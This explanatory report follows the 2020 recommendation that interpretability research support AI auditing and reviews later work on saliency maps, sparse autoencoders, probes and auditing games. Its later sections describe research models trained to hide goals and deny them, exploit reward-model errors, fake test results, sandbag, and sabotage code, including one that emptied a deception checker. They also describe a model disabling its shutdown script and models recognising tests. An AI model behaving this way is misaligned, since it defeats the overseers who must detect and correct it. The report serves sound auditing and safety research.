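# Interpretability Research for AI Auditing: A Recommendation of "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020)

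## What did the 2020 report recommend, and why?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that aims to explain how and why a model produces its outputs, often by studying its internal workings. Most current AI models are neural networks, which learn from data by adjusting a very large set of numbers called weights. Nobody writes down the rules they end up following, so outsiders have trouble checking a developer's claims about a model, such as that it treats men and women alike. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked AI developers and research funders to support interpretability research that would help auditors, who examine an AI system or its developer from outside. This was the sixth of their ten recommendations.

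The report began with an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco for 35 people from universities, industry labs and civil society. Jingying Yang of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, helped host it, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI Researchers Co-author Multistakeholder Report on Improving Verifiability in AI Development*. The original topic was trust in AI development generally, but the authors narrowed it to the checking of claims during the writing, partly in response to outside reviewers. Specialists drafted the parts on their own fields, and the final report had 59 authors. Authorship implied endorsement of the whole text only for the five lead authors, who came from OpenAI, the University of Cambridge and the Montreal institute Mila. The report did not go through formal peer review.

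By 2020, more than 80 organisations had published ethics principles for AI, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether anyone followed them. Brundage and colleagues compared the situation with air travel, where passengers rely on the technologies, laws and institutions behind airline safety rather than a manufacturer's publicity. They wanted AI developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge by evidence and argument, even without mathematical proof. "This system's decisions show statistical parity between demographic groups" is a fair candidate, while "we will act in society's interests" is much harder to test. They acknowledged that narrow claims are the easiest to verify, although the public mostly cares about broad ones.

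"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" grouped its recommendations under institutions, software and hardware. Besides the one on interpretability, three bear directly on auditing. A task force should work out how to conduct and fund third-party audits, which are assessments by independent bodies, often with access to non-public information. Standards bodies should develop requirements for audit trails, the logs of how a team designed, built and ran a system. Governments should pay for more computing power at universities so that academics can test companies' claims. Brundage and colleagues noted that AI auditing had no established techniques yet, and interpretability research was one possible source of them.

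How much an auditor can learn depends on her access. If a bank uses a model to decide on loans, an auditor with black-box access can only send the model applications and see its decisions. She might submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and count how often the decisions differ. If they never do, that gives some support to the bank's claim of equal treatment, but the model could still be inferring sex from shopping habits and scoring women lower as a result. With white-box access, she can also inspect the model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes an application. She could then look for where the model infers the applicant's sex, provided she has tools for interpreting those numbers. In arguing for academic computing power, Brundage and colleagues observed that testers who run their own copy of a model may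 find problems that remote testing misses.

### The case for interpretability in audits

The argument for the sixth recommendation starts from the loan auditor's problem, which is that claims about a system are hard to verify when it makes predictions without explanations and nobody can see how it works. Disagreement over what "interpretability" means makes this worse. Brundage and colleagues thought a precise technical definition was hard to find, because the right one depends on who is asking. A regulator may want to know how the loan model behaves across the whole range of applicants. A rejected applicant wants to know why it turned her down, and an answer that satisfies her may be of little use to the regulator. Some researchers use "interpretability" only for the regulator's question and "explainability" for the applicant's, though usage varies.

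Nor did the authors think that every system has to be interpretable. They gave three considerations for deciding how much it matters:

- It matters more in sensitive domains such as healthcare or autonomous driving, where a wrong prediction hurts people, and where people need to know what they could change to get a different result, as with a bank loan.
- It matters less for a model with a long enough record of good performance.
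- It matters less if greater interpretability has other costs, such as a loss of privacy.

The second consideration is in tension with the rest of the argument. A good record is evidence of how a model behaves under the conditions in which the record was compiled, and the model may behave differently when conditions change. The report did not discuss how long a record would have to be, or how an auditor should judge whether it still applies.

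"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" predicted that interpretability would eventually become "a key component of AI system audits" in sensitive domains. It expected some uses of AI to go ahead only if developers could give auditors an adequate understanding of how the model behaves. It said this was already so in finance, but in a single sentence that points to no particular rule. A footnote adds that New York was then investigating apparent sex discrimination in the credit limits of the Apple Card. The case illustrates why auditors need to understand how a model behaves, but the report was more careful about whether interpretability tools could meet that need.

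### Insight and faithfulness

The report proposed two criteria for a good interpretability method. The method should let users understand how the model reaches its predictions, for example so that they can compare the model's reasons with human judgment. Its explanations should also be faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model actually computes and are not merely plausible.

Brundage and colleagues cite an experiment that shows what an explanation can reveal. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad image classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten of these predictions, eight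 of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw the same photographs with explanations highlighting the parts behind each prediction, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample was small, and every student saw the explanations, so it is unclear how many would have noticed the snow just by looking again. Still, the change was large, and the students already knew that classifiers pick up this kind of accidental pattern.

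The explanations came from LIME, a method the same researchers had devised, which needs only black-box access. LIME divides a photograph into patches, greys out random sets of them, and records how the classifier's output changes. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting altered photographs more heavily the closer they are to the original, and shows the patches that push most strongly towards "wolf". Formally, it searches for the explanation g that minimises

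L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g imitates the model f in the neighbourhood πₓ of the photograph x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The two terms correspond roughly to faithfulness and insight, and they pull against each other, since a longer explanation can follow the model more closely but is harder to take in. Ribeiro and colleagues accepted that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. They settled for faithfulness near the one prediction at hand.

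An unfaithful tool might have highlighted the animal's ears and muzzle even though the classifier was using the snow. That explanation would have looked more sensible than the true one. A student who relied on it would have trusted the classifier more, and an auditor might have approved a system that misclassifies huskies in snow.

This was a real concern in 2020. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which the 2020 report cites, tested several methods that draw such highlighted pictures, known as saliency maps. In one test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, which destroys what the network has learned. A map that depends on the model ought to change, but the maps from one method, Guided Backpropagation, did not change at all. They also looked strikingly like the output of an edge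 detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without a trained model. In another test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a network could only memorise them and did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed both tests. Some methods fell in between. Their maps kept a similar look while the numbers behind them changed a good deal, so an analyst judging by eye could easily go wrong.

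Passing such a test shows only that a map depends on the model in some way, not that the map is right. Failing it may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the tasks used in the 2018 experiments had introduced a confounding factor, so some of the conclusions may reflect those tasks rather than faults in the methods. They considered evaluating saliency maps a fundamental open challenge.

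The underlying difficulty is the lack of ground truth, an independently known right answer to compare an explanation with. Ribeiro and colleagues knew that "snow" was correct because they had planted the flaw themselves. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model has no such answer. The problem is circular because, as Brundage and colleagues note, people who could reliably anticipate a model's behaviour in all circumstances would not need an interpretability method.

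In an audit, the developer may prefer a flattering explanation. Brundage and colleagues cited work on attacks that fool explanation methods such as LIME, and on training models to conceal unfairness from several such methods at once. They warned that researchers should not use interpretability to offer clear explanations where that is not feasible, and that without enough rigour it could serve "unjustified trust". They therefore concluded that researchers and funders should ask whether the research might eventually help to verify claims with high confidence. This is why the recommendation ends "with a focus on supporting risk assessment and auditing".

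### What the authors asked for

The recommendation is addressed to organisations that develop AI and to funding bodies, and it includes no action for regulators or auditors. That fits the state of the field, which Brundage and colleagues described in an appendix. Researchers had worked most on attribution methods, which identify the parts of an input, or the training examples, responsible for an output. The work on image classifiers was arguably the most advanced. Other researchers tried to describe a model's behaviour as a whole, either by approximating it with something simpler, such as a shallow decision tree, or by working out what its internal components do. Some had built interactive tools for exploring a model's errors. But most of the tools available suited machine-learning researchers studying interpretability. Few projects connected explanations of single cases with an account of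 the whole dataset. The published code rarely came with standard benchmarks or comparisons with rival methods, so an auditor in 2020 would have had little guidance on which of the many techniques to trust.

The authors named three directions that they considered under-explored. Each would serve an audit in a different way.

Without agreed criteria, objectives and frameworks, two auditors could apply different methods to the same loan model and reach opposite verdicts, with no standard for resolving the disagreement.

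*The provenance of a model.* Most methods explain only the finished model. The report recommended research into how the training data, the type of model and the training procedure made it that way. In the wolf experiment, an explanation of the finished classifier shows that it relies on snow. A study of provenance would trace that reliance to the 20 training photographs, which is where a developer would have to fix the problem.

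To make models *interpretable by default*, developers would constrain them from the start so that people can follow them without having to interpret them afterwards. This could ease the worry about faithfulness, because the explanation need not come from a second, approximate model. The usual objection is that such models give up flexibility, accuracy or efficiency, as Ribeiro and colleagues had argued. They had also argued that a linear model with five or ten features, whatever its merits in medicine, is unsuitable for text. The area is "under-explored" only in a relative sense, since the appendix lists seven existing works on building interpretable models.

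Brundage and colleagues did not present the list as complete, and they were openly uncertain about which directions would bear fruit.

### The 2021 restatement

In December 2021, twelve of the 2020 report's 59 authors returned to the subject in *Science*. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield et al., 2021) kept the criteria of insight and faithfulness and added a third principle, that developers should not misuse these techniques to give misleading explanations. The 2020 report had included this as a warning alongside the criteria. The 2021 paper acknowledged that turning the principles into practice that others can verify remained a challenge.

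The report then made more specific recommendations. It called for researchers to combine techniques to tackle ethical and safety problems, for example by making accidents and systematic biases easier to explain. It called for common standards for what interpretability requires in each domain, such as a faithful explanation of why a model's predictions differ between populations, and for tests of compliance with those standards. It also recommended identifying the domains where the context demands a high level of interpretability, and developing interpretable models that perform well there. For the loan model, the standards and tests would mean a written requirement to explain any gap between men's and women's approval rates, and a test of whether the bank's explanation meets it. An auditor could use these far more readily than a general call for research.

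The requests no longer include the study of how training produces a model, although Avin and colleagues did expect developers to record where their training data came from. The passage on interpretability does not mention auditing. Their diagram of the proposals groups interpretability with practices that developers adopt internally, and third-party auditing with measures that encourage outsiders to evaluate developers. The tests of compliance would be an obvious way to connect the two, but Avin and colleagues did not say who should run them.

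Neither text gave a budget, a deadline or a measure of success, or specified how much access to a model an auditor would need to use the tools. Another recommendation in the 2020 report was more concrete. It asked one or more AI labs to estimate the computing power behind a single project in great detail, and anyone can check whether a lab has done so. A promise to "support" interpretability research is much harder to falsify, so it is a poor verifiable claim by the report's own definition. When OpenAI announced the report, it listed all ten recommendations and promised to look at adopting "several of these mechanisms", but did not name which.

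## What has happened to the research it asked for?

The recommendation asked AI developers and funding bodies for support, and both have since put people and money into interpretability. The growth is clearest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. The podcast host Robert Wiblin says it grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, universities such as MIT and Harvard, and small research organisations such as Apollo Research.

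The companies mostly describe the work as a way to make their own models safer. Google DeepMind's team wants to detect deception, understand worrying behaviour and monitor models already in use, according to *Neel Nanda*, a profile of the team's leader by the research training programme MATS. At Anthropic, Jack Lindsey's team has used interpretability tools to audit new Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The 2020 report called for interpretability research to support this kind of risk assessment, but here the developer is assessing its own product. OpenAI has also researched models that are easier to interpret from the start.

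### Who pays, and for what

The US government took up the subject in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in part in *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition by the think tank CNAS. The plan observed that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and priority for these subjects in the next national research plan. The aim was wider use of AI in national security, rather than outside scrutiny of developers.

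DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly opened that programme, AI Forge, in June 2026. It is to fund university-led projects. Each is to receive $750,000 to $3 million, according to *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026), an article on a grants website. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information.

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the guide for applicants, calls for methods that let operators "accurately predict, explain, and audit model behavior" in critical missions. Another of its challenges is to let operators trace why an AI agent took a particular sequence of actions as it planned, used tools and updated its memory during a long task. The wording is close to the 2020 recommendation, but the auditor is a military or intelligence user, not an independent body. DARPA attributes its agenda to the Action Plan, conversations with the plan's authors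 and a January 2026 workshop with eight AI companies, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the 2020 report had any influence.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, in grants of up to £1 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund supports research on making AI systems behave as intended by any method, so its total is a poor measure of spending on interpretability.

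A more specific 2026 call from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for interpretability methods that detect or reduce deception by language models. Applicants' tools had to outperform methods that don't use a model's weights. The call excluded "general-purpose auditing techniques for AI" unless the work also measured an effect on deceptive behaviour. This is a narrower request than the 2020 recommendation, though a deception detector would be very useful to an auditor. A separate Schmidt Sciences call on trustworthy AI in general offered up to $5 million per project.

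### From heatmaps to the inside of language models

Researchers have also turned to studying models' activations, because marking the inputs that mattered to a model leaves out much of what an auditor would want to know. In 2020 the best-developed methods marked the pixels that had mattered to an image classifier. A similar map can mark the words that mattered to a language model, but it doesn't show whether the model internally represents its own answer as false.

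Activations are hard to read because a single number in them rarely stands for a single thing. The model spreads each concept over many numbers, and each number plays a part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It works in four steps:

1. The language model reads some text, and the researcher copies its activations at one layer. This is a list of numbers, x.
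2. An encoder converts x into a much longer list, f, in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry is a "feature".
3. A decoder tries to rebuild x from f. Every feature has its own direction, and the decoder adds these directions together in proportion to how active each feature is. The result is x̂.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder, over a very large number of examples, to make a loss as small as possible.

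In symbols:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Training adjusts W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activity of the features, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose x is (3.1, 4.0) and the SAE has four features. The first three have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the fourth stays at 0, and λ is 0.1. The SAE could set the first feature to 3.1 and the second to 4.0. That rebuilds x perfectly, but the penalty is 0.1 × 7.1, so the loss is 0.71. Or it could set only the third feature, to 5. The rebuilt list is then (3.0, 4.0), with a squared error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.5, for a loss of 0.51. Training favours the second solution, which is slightly less accurate but uses one feature instead of two.

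The penalty has the side effect of making the SAE slightly understate how strongly the third feature is present. The best value for that feature is 5.01 with the penalty and would be 5.06 without it. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues proposed a variant to address problems this kind of penalty causes in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

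The features an SAE learns have no preset meanings. A researcher, or another language model, reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a label. If a bank used a language model to read loan applications, one feature might get the label "applicant is a woman". The label is a guess about what the feature represents, and it doesn't show that the model uses the feature in its decision.

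Both readers and AI systems can easily overlook this. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write audit reports on 60 policy passages, using evidence from another model's internals. The auditor model cited 93% of the SAE entries it received. When Yoo swapped in entries that belonged to a different passage, it cited 96%. A more capable auditor might do better, but in this experiment the auditor cited readable labels whether or not they were relevant.

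Three other tools come up repeatedly in audits:

- A *steering vector* is a direction in the activations that stands for some concept. Researchers often compute it by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from those on a contrasting set. Adding it while the model runs strengthens the concept and subtracting it weakens the concept, so they can test whether it affects behaviour.
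- The *logit lens* takes activations from a middle layer and applies the model's final step, which turns activations into a score for each possible next word. This gives a rough view of the words the model is leaning towards partway through its computation.
- An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. An auditor could ask it whether the model under examination believes it is being tested. The answer is easy to read but may be wrong, and DARPA warns that automated explanation in general could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives".

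### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

For a time, SAEs were the field's main hope. In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's team named scaling them to larger models as one of its two main goals. Researchers hoped that SAE features might be the concepts a model actually uses, which an auditor could then read through as a list.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs were useful for the practical task of recognising harmful requests. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. They trained both on about 4,000 prompts to a small Google model. Some contained jailbreaks, wording that gets a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks the classifiers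 had not seen. It also included requests that only looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features fitted them well but did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE loses information relevant to harm.

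Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a classifier with only a few meaningful features should have had fewer chances to learn accidental patterns. They gave SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in it, based on both their own experiment and similarly poor results that other groups had found on other tasks. For example, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that simple methods could match SAEs even at spotting flaws in datasets, where SAEs had looked promising.

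In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) dealt with the lack of ground truth by testing SAEs on artificial data made from features they had chosen. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. This is a bad result, though the figure doesn't apply directly to real language models, which may be organised differently.

Sam Marks, who had worked on finding hidden goals in models, objected to the conclusion drawn from the harmful-prompt test. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that work better on unfamiliar cases. If so, the result would be evidence against a theory about which classifiers generalise, not against SAEs in particular. The Google DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one implied that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

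Marks thought most of interpretability's value lay in cases where nobody can collect examples that isolate the problem. He and colleagues had used SAE features to remove gender from a classifier that guessed people's occupations from their biographies, without any data that separated gender from occupation. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that the task was easier than it had seemed, but maintained that harder versions would still need interpretability. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise in practice if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

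A probe helps an auditor mainly when she already knows what to look for. If she suspects that the bank's model infers the applicant's sex, she can collect applications from men and women and train a probe on them, which takes little compute and works well. Without a particular suspicion, she has nothing to train a probe on. Both sides in this exchange thought SAEs could still be useful for generating hypotheses.

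### The turn to pragmatic aims

In late 2025 Nanda's team went further and gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which sets out the new approach, recommends choosing a measurable task connected to a real safety problem and trying the simplest methods first. The team regretted spending much of 2024 improving SAEs on technical scores, such as reconstruction error, without knowing what better scores would make possible.

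Anthropic's existing alignment tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become good at recognising tests. After Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary steering here, despite the effort researchers had put into them. Nanda (2025) used this case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for grounding research in tasks of this kind.

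Sometimes the simplest method doesn't involve the model's internals. The team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The model seemed to be protecting itself, but when they read its written reasoning, they found that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it clearly that shutdown took priority, it always complied. A developer could do this without interpretability tools, and an outside auditor could do most of it with black-box access if she could see the model's reasoning.

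Some commenters on the post criticized the pragmatic turn. One objection was that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that nobody could have planned Newton's or Darwin's work by asking what it would be good for. Defenders replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. The team conceded that more ambitious work might succeed with time, and its members disagreed about how much of it to fund. The team maintained only that too many researchers were already drawn to such work.

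Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had argued for urgency earlier in 2025. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, draws on his essay to estimate that reliably understanding the inside of models could take five to ten years. Since some forecasts put human-level AI as early as 2027, the memo concludes that the government should speed up the research. Nanda's team also reasoned that time may be short, but favored using whatever already works. 80,000 Hours quotes Nanda as "a big convert to probes".

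Neither side had clearly prevailed by 2026, but funders had accepted much of the pragmatic case. Schmidt Sciences called probes the best current method for detecting deception, and refused to fund work on SAE training that did not measure an effect on monitoring or steering. DARPA had the more ambitious goal of a broadly applicable "causal science of model behavior" that could establish which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they will behave under stress, although it acknowledged that present methods do not scale.

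### Progress on the three directions

The 2020 report named three under-explored directions: agreed criteria for the research, the provenance of models, and models that are interpretable by default. Progress on them has been uneven.

*Criteria.* Researchers now have shared lists of open problems and some common tests, an improvement on 2020, when published methods rarely came with standard comparisons. For example, SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs, includes one that began as another group's experiment on making a model forget selected knowledge. But a benchmark is useful only if a good score means something to the person relying on the tool, and the Google DeepMind team's regrets about 2024 show that a field can spend a long time improving a score without knowing whether it does.

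There is still no agreement on what counts as interpretability. Schmidt Sciences calls training a probe "a common interpretability technique". Marks does not count it if the researcher only uses the probe as a classifier and never examines what it has learned. The harmful-prompt experiment was a success for interpretability on the first view, because a tool that reads activations worked almost perfectly, but a failure on the second. DARPA's definition is broader than either, since it includes explaining an agent's failures without access to its internals. An auditor therefore learns little from reading that a company "used interpretability" in its safety testing.

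*Provenance* has had less attention than SAEs, but it has produced some practical results. Smith and colleagues used SAE features to check their data and found that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with brackets. A classifier could have learned to detect the brackets instead of harm, as the wolf classifier had learned to detect snow. They corrected the data before running the test. Marks reported, in work on finding a model's hidden goal, that searching the training data by meaning was a strong alternative to SAEs. That method doesn't need access to activations, but it does need the training data, which an outside auditor may not get.

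Another approach is model diffing, which compares a model before and after a stage of training to find what changed. If a bank retrained its loan model, an auditor could concentrate on the differences instead of starting again. Smith and colleagues listed model diffing among the topics they planned to study after SAEs. AI Forge calls for comparisons of behaviour between versions of a model, and for a verifiable record of everything that went into it, including parts that other AI systems wrote. An auditor could learn from such a record which data the developer used, but not which of the data caused a given behaviour, which was the question the 2020 report raised.

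In 2025, OpenAI tried to make language models that are interpretable by default. Its researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, while forcing most of the weights to be zero. Each unit then connected to only a few others, so the researchers could find the small group of connections responsible for a simple task and follow what each one did. At a given size, the sparser models were easier to understand but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remained a challenge, and commercial models have many thousands of times more.

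Others apply the constraint only during later training. Schmidt Sciences points to a method that fine-tunes an existing model by changing only features that people can interpret. This avoids building a weaker model from scratch, but everything the model learned earlier remains just as hard to interpret.

Developers have little commercial reason to accept worse performance in return for a model that outsiders can understand. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests that federal agencies could give them a reason by preferring more interpretable systems when buying AI for high-stakes uses. The agencies would first need a way to rank systems by interpretability, which the memo says is currently difficult.

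## Can interpretability tools help an auditor find what a model hides?

An auditing game is one way to test whether an interpretability tool helps people find what a model hides. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and others investigate the model without knowing what that behaviour is. Because the first team knows the behaviour, the game provides the ground truth that was missing in 2020, as the planted snow did in the wolf experiment.

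### The game of March 2025

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025, describes a game about reward models. A reward model is an AI that imitates human judgement by scoring a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They used generated documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models really make these errors. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, and it exploited the other five as well. Nothing connects the 52 behaviours except that they supposedly earn high scores, so the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models. They also trained it never to admit to this aim.

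Four teams then investigated. After a period of open exploration, they learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its root cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. Some teams asked the model to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Others wrote the opening words of its replies, a technique called prefilling, to get it to reveal what it was hiding. Three of the four teams succeeded.

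The best team used an SAE. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One feature was most active on training documents about reward-model errors. This search took one researcher 90 minutes. Teams that had found these documents could read the list of errors in them or ask the model about those errors. The team that failed had no access to the training data.

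Anthropic later used the same sentence as a query for semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to the query, and found the crucial documents just as well as with the SAE. Both the sentence and the documents are about AI systems that behave badly, so connecting them didn't require looking inside the model, although the SAE had at first seemed to extract information hidden in it.

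Semantic search failed on a different question, which was why a model had added chocolate to an omelette recipe. An auditor who searches the training data for the recipe finds other recipes. But the SAE features that are active while the model writes the recipe include some about reward-model errors, as well as the expected ones about cooking. The researchers switched the reward-model features on and off and established that they caused the model to add the chocolate. This test is much better evidence that an explanation is faithful than a feature's label alone.

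Anthropic concluded that its work did not yet show whether interpretability adds value to audits in practice. That seems right, because four teams are too few for a comparison, and a real developer's data may not contain a small set of documents that explains the problem. In the discussion of the post, a reader worried that the methods might fail on aims learned through reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. One of the researchers agreed that the explicit documents were plausibly important to every technique in the study.

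Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download, so that outsiders could experiment with it. Two prompting techniques had exposed the reward-model errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, but they almost never did so with the replica. The researchers then examined the 20 most active features in an SAE that another company had trained on ordinary Llama. One feature fired when the model added needless decimal points, recommended films or urged people to vote, all of which exploit supposed errors. An auditor would want to find a common cause like this. However, the feature also responded to chemistry and technology in general, and the researchers already knew what the model was hiding. They were unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

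### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A game with a single model gives little evidence about which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. Each behaviour has four versions, because the researchers instilled it with either example conversations or documents describing it, and then trained the model not to confess using either a weaker or a stronger method.

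The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it could always converse with the target. The researchers compared conversation alone with conversation plus one of 12 tools. They ran each of these 13 configurations 16 times on every target model, for more than 11,000 audits in total. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each audit and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. This is a generous test, since a real auditor would still have to work out which guess was true.

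The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with conversation alone. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. In each, a second model writes many varied prompts. The target then continues raw text, writes the user's side of a conversation, or completes an answer the tool has begun. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than conversation alone.

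White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and were trained less strongly against confession. On these, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with conversation alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool. On models trained more strongly against confession, white-box tools made the agent perform slightly worse. Activation oracles and one type of steering vector did best, while SAEs and the logit lens added little on any type of model. Steering the target towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

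Some individual cases were more encouraging. One planted behaviour is scepticism about specific proposals to regulate AI. In its easiest version, the agent found this in 1 of 16 audits with conversation alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. The SAE showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent kept asking about AI policy until the bias appeared. But two black-box tools succeeded in 15 of 16 audits. When Sheshadri and colleagues announced the benchmark in March 2026, they gave slightly different figures but the same overall picture. With conversation alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time across all behaviours. On this behaviour, it succeeded 88% of the time with activation oracles and 0% with conversation alone.

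No white-box tool helped with the model that favours Anthropic researchers. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 audits of the versions with the weaker training.

Some tools produced good evidence without leading the agent to the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and give three explanations:

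- *Agents neglect useful tools.* In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it.
- *Noise distracts them.* Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted its effort on these false leads.
- *Evidence doesn't supply the hypothesis.* One model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. An SAE feature about the formats of competitive programming problems pointed the right way, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

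A tool can therefore be accurate and still not help an auditor, and a benchmark of the tool's output alone would not show this. A more capable agent or an experienced person might make better use of the same evidence.

Better tools may also change the ranking. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama to have known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviours. An agent with this add-on succeeded in 59% of AuditBench audits, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, which makes the lead much smaller. The add-on needs access to the model's weights, but its output is the model's own account of itself, which may be wrong. On the rebuilt reward-model case, it revealed 16 of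 the 52 behaviours but never the aim behind them.

### Saboteurs, open and concealed

In the games so far, every model had something to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) also included harmless models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to evade detection. They gave an auditor these three versions along with two harmless ones, without saying which was which. The auditor had two hours and about 2,100 test conversations from Petri, an automated agent that probes models for bad behaviour.

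The auditor identified all five correctly. Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the harmless models also misbehaved in minor ways and the damning examples barely affected the averages. The auditor found these examples by reading the conversations with the worst scores. In one, a user asked a saboteur to repair a program that checks AI outputs for signs of deception, and the saboteur emptied the program's list of things to look for. The evidence came from the models' actions and written reasoning, and Treutlein and colleagues report no contribution from interpretability tools.

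They expected it to be much harder to catch a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes. An earlier game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), supports this. One team trained models to underperform deliberately on certain tests, and another tried to identify them. Shenoy and colleagues report that ten detection methods, including probes on the models' activations, failed to do so reliably. Their own add-on made these models describe some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, but it also did so in 15.8% of responses from comparable models that weren't sandbagging. Such a description might justify examining a model further, but it is weak evidence that the model is sandbagging.

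### Auditing for bias

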